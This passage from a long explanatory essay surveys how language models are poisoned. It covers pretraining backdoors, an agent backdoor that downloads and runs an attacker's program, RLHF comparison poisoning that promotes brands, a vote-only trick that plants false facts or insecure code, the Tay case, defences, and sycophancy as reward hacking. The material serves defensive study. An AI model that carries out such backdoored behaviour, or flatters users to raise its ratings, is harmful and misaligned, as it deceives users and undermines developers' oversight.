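To explain such exponents, they analysed a simplified model in which each example concerns one feature and a few clean examples are far more informative than the rest. With only a few clean examples per feature, a single false one can ruin the feature, and the share of poison determines how many features are ruined. With many, the poison makes every feature slightly wrong. For one typical setting, the exponent is 1/2 in the first case, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth of its original value cuts the damage to a tenth. In the second case the exponent is 1, and the same change cuts the damage to a hundredth.

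The first case resembles a rare trigger, which has no clean examples. But Halder and colleagues measured overall quality, not backdoors, and they call the link between their theory and real language models a hypothesis. They also warn that the power law may not hold at very small shares.

If general damage scaled as a power of the poison's share of the training data, 250 documents would do almost none. If 1 per cent of poison raised perplexity by 5 per cent, then 0.00016 per cent, the share for the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, would raise it by about 0.06 per cent with an exponent of 1/2 and 0.0008 per cent with an exponent of 1. A few hundred pages from a project like Poison Fountain would therefore be unlikely to make models worse in general.

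### What later training removes

Before releasing a chatbot, developers normally fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers. They often follow this with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor survives this further training.

The researchers also tested how the German backdoor held up under further pretraining on clean text. It weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and could not explain the pattern. In one test, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this but left much of the reaction to the trigger itself. That change would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

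Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much better. For Pythia, 2,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely, and for GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples cut its success rate to below 30 per cent. This test favours the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to oppose.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoning survive ordinary post-training, using attacks with four different goals. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then applied fine-tuning and preference training.

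| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the user's or operator's prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more text than a handwritten attack in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

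The third behaviour may have failed because safety training contains many harmful requests with safe answers, which directly counter the poison, whereas ordinary training examples have nothing to do with a gibberish trigger. Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complex pattern. The poison still affected the models, which often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present instead of the behaviour the attacker wanted.

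Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish backdoor with less poisoned text. It survived post-training at 0.001 per cent of the training data, or a million tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001 per cent, or 100,000 tokens. This roughly agrees with Souly and colleagues, whose attack failed with about 168,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. It also suggests that a gibberish backdoor can survive post-training with not much more poisoned text than they used. However, Zhang and colleagues trained on the same total amount of text in every run, so their results can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned tokens matters.

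They consider even 0.1 per cent practical, because Wikipedia makes up 4.3 per cent of a typical dataset and Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives about 0.28 per cent of the dataset, but an attacker would have to vandalise the whole encyclopedia to reach that share.

Backdoors planted after pretraining don't always survive later training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. In models of three sizes, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted with a smaller share of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and co-workers in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in large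 models. Survival seems to depend on the behaviour, the model and the later training, and nobody can yet predict it from the number of planted documents.

### False facts

The fourth behaviour in the table is closest to ordinary misinformation. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether Texas or California is larger. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, trained on poisoned answers to 40 of them and tested on the other 10. After training, one 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The attack used no trigger, so anyone who asked could have received the false answer.

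The attack counted as a success if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Such a result is evidence of a changed belief, but it doesn't measure how often a chatbot would state the error unprompted in conversation.

Planting a false medical claim, such as that two drugs are safe to take together, would be the same kind of attack. If the counting argument is right, the attacker would need many pages to outweigh what others have written about aspirin, but perhaps only a few for a drug that hardly anyone mentions. Comparisons of states and printers can't show whether this holds for drugs. Zhang and colleagues tested false facts only with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, and a developer may later train the model on medical texts that correct the error.

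### A command instead of gibberish

Gibberish is easy to learn because almost any random text will do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder and more dangerous behavior to an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. They wanted the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's website when the trigger appeared.

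Poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens. The models then went through three stages of training on clean data: fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. There were two triggers, an ordinary-looking string that users' own requests might contain and a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the model reads. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after all three stages.

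| Parameters | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the request as a success if at least one attempt contained the malicious command. A success rate of 92.7 per cent could therefore mean that as few as 8 per cent of attempts succeeded on average. They argue that this measure suits the threat because a widely used agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

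The later training hardly weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

The rare trigger did worse than the ordinary-looking one, so a trigger's success depends on more than its rarity. The tests also differed in where the trigger appeared, since the rare string was in a block of extra text attached to an unrelated task, while the ordinary-looking one was part of the request itself.

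Planting far fewer documents had little effect. With the rare trigger and the largest model, the success rate was 20 per cent at a poisoned share of 0.1 per cent in the run used for comparison. It was 0.8 per cent at a share of 0.01 per cent, and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the last two is probably noise. Those 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, produced the command on about one request in 70, even with 32 attempts at each. The wording of the poison also mattered a great deal. With another kind of planted document, the ordinary-looking trigger's success rate in the largest model was 3.2 per cent instead of 92.7.

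All these runs used 100 billion tokens, so they don't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant for a more complex behaviour. Larger models did learn more from the same poison, which fits Souly and colleagues' suggestion. Hu and colleagues expect models far larger than 4 billion parameters to be at least as vulnerable, but have not trained one.

### "Any model can be permanently corrupted"

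Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to give one bad response to one phrase, and the models wrote normally without it. This is much narrower than the common press claim that a few hundred documents can permanently corrupt any AI model. They write that they did not demonstrate any successful end-to-end attack, because they had not shown that a backdoor survives realistic post-training. Clean training weakened or removed their German backdoor, which is evidence against the claim that the corruption is permanent.

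The researchers put the planted documents directly into the training set, whereas an outsider would first have to get them past a crawler and the developer's filters. If one planted page in 20 got through, an attacker who needed 250 in the training set would have to publish 5,000, which one person could still do.

### Finding the poison or the backdoor

Filtering is less effective against an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents. If a filter removes 90 per cent of planted documents, the attacker can publish 2,500 instead of 250. The same filter would be a much greater obstacle to someone who needed to plant 0.1 per cent of a trillion tokens. How many documents a filter catches also depends on the behaviour the attacker is trying to teach the model. Zhang and colleagues think that a check for improbable text might detect gibberish, but that false claims in fluent English would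 probably pass most filters.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before the computer runs them. A developer can require a person to approve risky commands, or run the agent in an isolated environment where a malicious program can do little harm. These precautions don't require finding the trigger or the planted documents.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several known rates, and check which ones remain after training. Because the developer knows the triggers, the test could measure how well backdoors survive the complete training process in models larger than outside researchers can afford to train.

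## A chatbot updated on what its users write and rate

A planted web page reaches a language model only if a crawler collects it and the developer keeps it. A chatbot's users can have a more direct route, because developers may train a model on what users write to it or on how they rate its answers. The best-known chatbot that users are said to have poisoned is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later.

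### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Tay imitated a young American woman, and Microsoft told people that it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. A few hours after Tay's release, someone on the 4chan message board encouraged others to flood the chatbot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, many of them offensive, and another report in the database mentions a call for genocide.

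Much of this involved no learning, because Tay would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole in less* (2016) found, from a search of Tay's tweets, that many of the nastiest were copied this way. But Tay was not repeating a user when it was asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist and answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The Verge took such replies as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse.

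Microsoft's statements are compatible with both explanations. In a statement quoted by The Verge, the company wrote that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how some people were talking to it. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which could refer to the repeat command. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch.

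A tweet that Tay copied on request isn't data poisoning, because the copying didn't depend on any change to the model. Microsoft could have prevented it by removing the command. The Gervais reply might be a result of poisoning, but none of these reports links it to anything a user had taught Tay. Microsoft had built Tay from public data that it said it had filtered, and Tay may have combined phrases from that data badly. Within 15 hours, Tay both called feminism a "cancer" and wrote that it loved feminism. If users had pushed the model steadily in one direction, its remarks would probably have been more consistent.

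Microsoft could have settled whether users had retrained Tay by putting the same questions to a copy that had never talked to the public. Without that comparison, the evidence for poisoning is a handful of odd replies. The case is better evidence that strangers will attack a public chatbot within hours than that they can retrain one. The NIST taxonomy and PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's catalogue, still list it as poisoning.

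### Turning comparisons into scores

Developers now commonly train chatbots on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, describe three steps:

- the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model on examples of good answers;
- a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give every answer a score;
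- the developer trains the language model further so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model usually relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$p(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

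Only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 means that people are equally likely to choose either answer, and a large positive difference means that nearly everyone chooses $A$. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If $a$ people chose $A$ and $b$ chose $B$, the loss for this one prompt, with $d$ for the difference, is

$$-a\log\sigma(d)-b\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

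It is lowest when $\sigma(d)=a/(a+b)$, which gives $d=\ln(a/b)$. If 90 of 100 raters prefer $A$, the difference is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

Five false votes for $B$ would lower the difference to $\ln(90/15)$, about 1.8, and the reward model would still score $A$ clearly higher. An attacker would need 81 false votes to reverse the preference. But if only three honest people have compared the answers to a rare question, and all three chose $A$, five false votes for $B$ make the difference $\ln(3/5)$, about −0.5, and the reward model scores the attacker's answer higher. In a dataset of a million comparisons, those five votes are 0.0005 per cent of the total but 62.5 per cent of the votes on that question.

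A developer who knows only the overall share of false votes could therefore badly misjudge the danger. The share of false votes on one topic may matter more, just as a planted document has more effect on a phrase that hardly anyone else uses. The example is simplified because it fits each question separately. A real reward model is a neural network that uses the same parameters for all questions, so honest votes on similar questions can counteract the false ones, and false votes can also affect answers the attacker never rated.

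### How training amplifies a small bias

Baumgärtner and colleagues used Best-of-N, one of several methods for the last step of RLHF. For each prompt, the language model writes $N$ answers. The reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the language model on the highest-scoring answer. The developer can then repeat the process with the updated model.

Suppose a model mentions a certain brand in 5 per cent of its answers, and the reward model always gives such answers the highest score. With 32 answers per prompt, the chance that at least one mentions the brand is

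$$1-0.95^{32}\approx 0.81$$

After one round, 81 per cent of the new training examples would mention the brand. If the model had started at 0.1 per cent, the figure would be only 3 per cent. An attacker who wants fast results has to influence both models, so that the language model sometimes writes the desired answer and the reward model gives it a high score.

### Comparisons that promote a brand

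Baumgärtner and colleagues tested an attack in which someone adds false comparisons to a public dataset. Many developers use such datasets because paying people to compare answers is expensive. The attacker wants the chatbot to mention a particular name more often, either favourably or unfavourably. For example, a company might want praise for its own product or criticism of a competitor's.

The researchers chose six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite the preferred answers in the dataset so that each mentioned the target in the desired tone. For praise of Coca Cola, the false comparisons took three forms:

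- an answer praising Coca Cola beats the answer that people had originally rejected;
- an answer praising Coca Cola beats one criticising it;
- the answer that people had originally rejected beats one criticising Coca Cola.

They poisoned two datasets. Stanford Human Preferences has 349,000 training comparisons derived from votes on Reddit, and the 3,500 false ones were 1 per cent. The other dataset, part of a collection called HH-RLHF, has 44,000 comparisons between answers to users' prompts, and the 2,000 false ones were 4.6 per cent. The attacker's answers also made up 5.1 per cent of the Reddit fine-tuning examples and 2.3 per cent of the HH-RLHF ones.

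The table shows how often the reward models agreed with honest raters, and how often they scored an attacker's answer higher than the one honest raters had chosen. The figures for the attacker's answers are averages over all six targets and both tones.

| Dataset and reward model | Agreed with honest raters | Preferred the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, clean | 71.8% | 22.2% |
| HH-RLHF, poisoned | 71.8% | 87.8% |
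| Reddit, clean | 72.6% | 64.7% |
| Reddit, poisoned | 72.7% | 89.8% |

The poison left the accuracy on honest comparisons unchanged, so a developer who checked only this figure would not notice the attack. The attacker's answers were also hard to filter out because they closely resembled the originals. But even the clean Reddit model preferred them in almost two thirds of cases, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished answers than people on Reddit do. The poison therefore explains less of the final figure for Reddit than for HH-RLHF.

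The researchers then trained a language model with 11 billion parameters through three rounds of Best-of-N. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more frequent and appeared in answers to at least 10 per cent of test prompts. The attack succeeded in 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. When the desired tone was favourable, the model mentioned the target in at least 95 per cent of its answers for all six targets on HH-RLHF and for four of six on Reddit. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases they stayed at 3 per cent or less.

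These results fit the idea that the attacker's share of the data on one topic matters. False comparisons were at most 5% of each dataset, but probably a large majority of the comparisons in which a mention of Pfizer or Coca Cola made the difference, because honest raters had seldom been asked whether praising either company made an answer better.

The most successful attacks would also be the easiest to discover. A day of testing would reveal that a chatbot brings up Coca-Cola in nearly every answer, even on unrelated subjects. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they did not try this. They also tested only one language model and one method of reinforcement learning.

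A clean reward model may be a defence. In one test, it chose among a poisoned language model's answers and picked few that mentioned the target until a majority of the answers did. If a developer takes the fine-tuning examples and the comparisons from different sources, an attacker therefore has to poison both. Trusted comparisons alone may be enough, although the test used the clean reward model only to choose among answers, not to train the language model.

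An attacker can also have more dangerous goals than advertising. Researchers have shown that poisoned ratings can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

### An attacker who can only ask and vote

The attacker in *Best-of-Venom* writes the answers as well as the ratings. An ordinary chatbot user can only write a prompt and click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer. This looks much safer for the developer, since a user can't upvote a false claim the model never makes.

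*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the response if it gives the false statement and downvotes it if it gives the true one. In one experiment, the false statements described an invented animal called a wag.

The random choice is important because of how this kind of training works. Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs no comparisons and no separate reward model. It measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer $y$:

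$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\pi_\theta$ is the model during it. If an answer becomes twice as probable, $r_\theta$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. KTO raises $r_\theta$ for upvoted answers and lowers it for downvoted ones. If the model already gives an answer every time, an upvote has no effect because the answer can't become more probable. An answer the model never gives can't receive a vote. When two answers are about equally likely, the attacker can vote on both, and the votes can change their probabilities substantially.

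GPT-5 followed the instruction and produced the attacker's statement in 43 per cent of attempts, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did so in 47 per cent. Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers used for most of their tests, produced it in 68 per cent, sometimes with other text around it.

They trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset. They then asked it about the same subjects without the instruction to choose at random. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer. In the multiple-choice tests, it had to choose between the true answer and the false one.

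| Attack | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, attacker writes the training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, votes only | 51% | no clear effect |
| Invented animal, votes only, with the target question added to each prompt | 65% | no clear effect |
| False financial news, votes only | 81% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code, votes only | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice tests and the false news in 34 per cent. The attack hardly changed its score on a short general knowledge test, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed it.

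The last column matters more for judging the danger, since real users rarely give a chatbot the false answer as an option. For invented facts and false news, the model went back to its normal answers in every test with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 per cent of them were the attacker's. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the attacker's answer 16 per cent of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a developer's ratings. The abstract's claim that a single user can insert new facts is therefore true mostly for multiple-choice tests.

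The finding on insecure code is more serious. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that fetch data from a website without checking its security certificate, which lets someone else on the network read or alter the data. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model did so in 60 per cent of open tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than make it accept a new fact. A lot of ordinary code on the web skips the check, so the model had probably learned in pretraining to write code both with and without it.

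The researchers repeated the test with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which puts $r_\theta$ into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's score. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but their figures are much weaker, at 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open questions. A developer who uses DPO may be considerably safer, although one experiment is not enough to be sure.

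### Does the number of votes matter, or the share?

Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for planted documents. Their best evidence is that a model trained on 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 clean ones still chose the false news in 73 per cent of multiple-choice tests. If they are right, one person could cast enough votes in an afternoon to poison a chatbot, however popular it is.

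But the clean examples came from a general collection of prompts, so few of them were likely to be about that day's share prices. Hillel and colleagues explain the result by saying that clean feedback is largely unrelated to the false claim and so can't cancel it. If so, honest votes on the same subject should cancel it, as in the Bradley-Terry example with 90 honest votes, but the researchers did not test this. A chatbot with many users would receive plenty of honest votes on popular subjects such as the stock market, but hardly any on a small company or a rarely used programming library.

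### Which ratings a developer should trust

According to Hillel and colleagues, providers of large models collect ratings from paid annotators and ordinary users, and periodically use them to update their models. The researchers worked with models that anyone can download, so they could not examine the safeguards of any commercial service. Their experiments therefore apply to a developer who trains directly on users' unfiltered votes.

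Paid annotators are easier to check. A developer can give the same two answers to three people, chosen at random, and accept the majority's choice. If 5 per cent of annotators are malicious and the honest ones always choose correctly, a false majority needs at least two malicious people out of three, which has a probability of

$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95+0.05^3\approx 0.007$$

The share of false ratings falls from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but the developer pays for three times as many ratings. The method works less well if an attacker can influence a contractor that supplies all the annotators, because the three choices are then no longer independent.

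In an ordinary chat, usually only the person who asked sees the answer, so nobody else can outvote a malicious user. That user also chooses the topic, which is a considerable advantage over the annotators, who have to rate whatever prompts they are given. Capping each account's votes would help only a little, since an attacker who needs 200 votes could cast ten from each of 20 accounts.

A limit on similar conversations would be harder to avoid. Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, but they always asked for a random choice between two given answers, and few honest users have a reason to make that request so many times. A developer could discard such conversations or send them to a paid annotator. The researchers did not test such a filter, and an attacker who knew about it might find a less conspicuous way to obtain the false answer.

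Developers can also compare users' votes with the scores of a reward model trained only on ratings from trusted annotators. If a vote differs sharply from the model's score, someone can review it before it enters the training set. This would also delay some of the most useful votes, such as those from a specialist who recognises an error that the annotators missed.

An attacker could also manipulate the source of a public dataset. The Reddit comparisons in *Best-of-Venom* come from users' votes, so an attacker could post favourable comments about a product and upvote them from several accounts before anyone collects the data. *Best-of-Venom* instead added finished comparisons to the dataset, so we don't know how many comments and votes this would take.

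Neither study reports an attack on the ratings of a live chatbot. But outsiders would be unlikely to discover one, because only the developer can see who upvoted what.

### Honest votes for flattery

Ratings can also damage a model when nobody means any harm, because many people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI published an account of sycophancy in its GPT-4o model. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. Hillel and colleagues cite the episode as an example of the risk of learning from user feedback.

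Suppose 60 of 100 honest users prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. The fitted difference in score is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4, in favour of flattery. That is a mild preference, but Best-of-N always selects the answer with the highest score. If the answers are otherwise equally good, it will select a flattering one whenever the model has written one. After a few rounds, nearly all the answers may flatter the user, even though 40 of the 100 preferred accuracy.

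This is a form of reward hacking, in which training finds a way to raise the score without achieving what the developer wanted. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that their attacker creates the same kind of shortcut on purpose. The damage may look similar, but the remedies differ. Removing suspicious accounts doesn't stop flattery, because the votes that reward it come from ordinary users on all sorts of subjects. The developer has to either change what people judge, for instance by having annotators check the facts separately from the tone, or test whether each new version agrees with users who state something false.

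The pattern of votes can help to distinguish an attacker's false votes from users' votes for flattery. One attacker's votes should be concentrated on a few subjects and perhaps on a few accounts, while votes for flattery should be spread widely. But if thousands of a politician's supporters upvote every answer that praises him, they may all be sincere, and some may also have agreed to do it together. A developer can't tell from the votes why they voted that way, but can limit how far any one group moves the model's answers on a subject.
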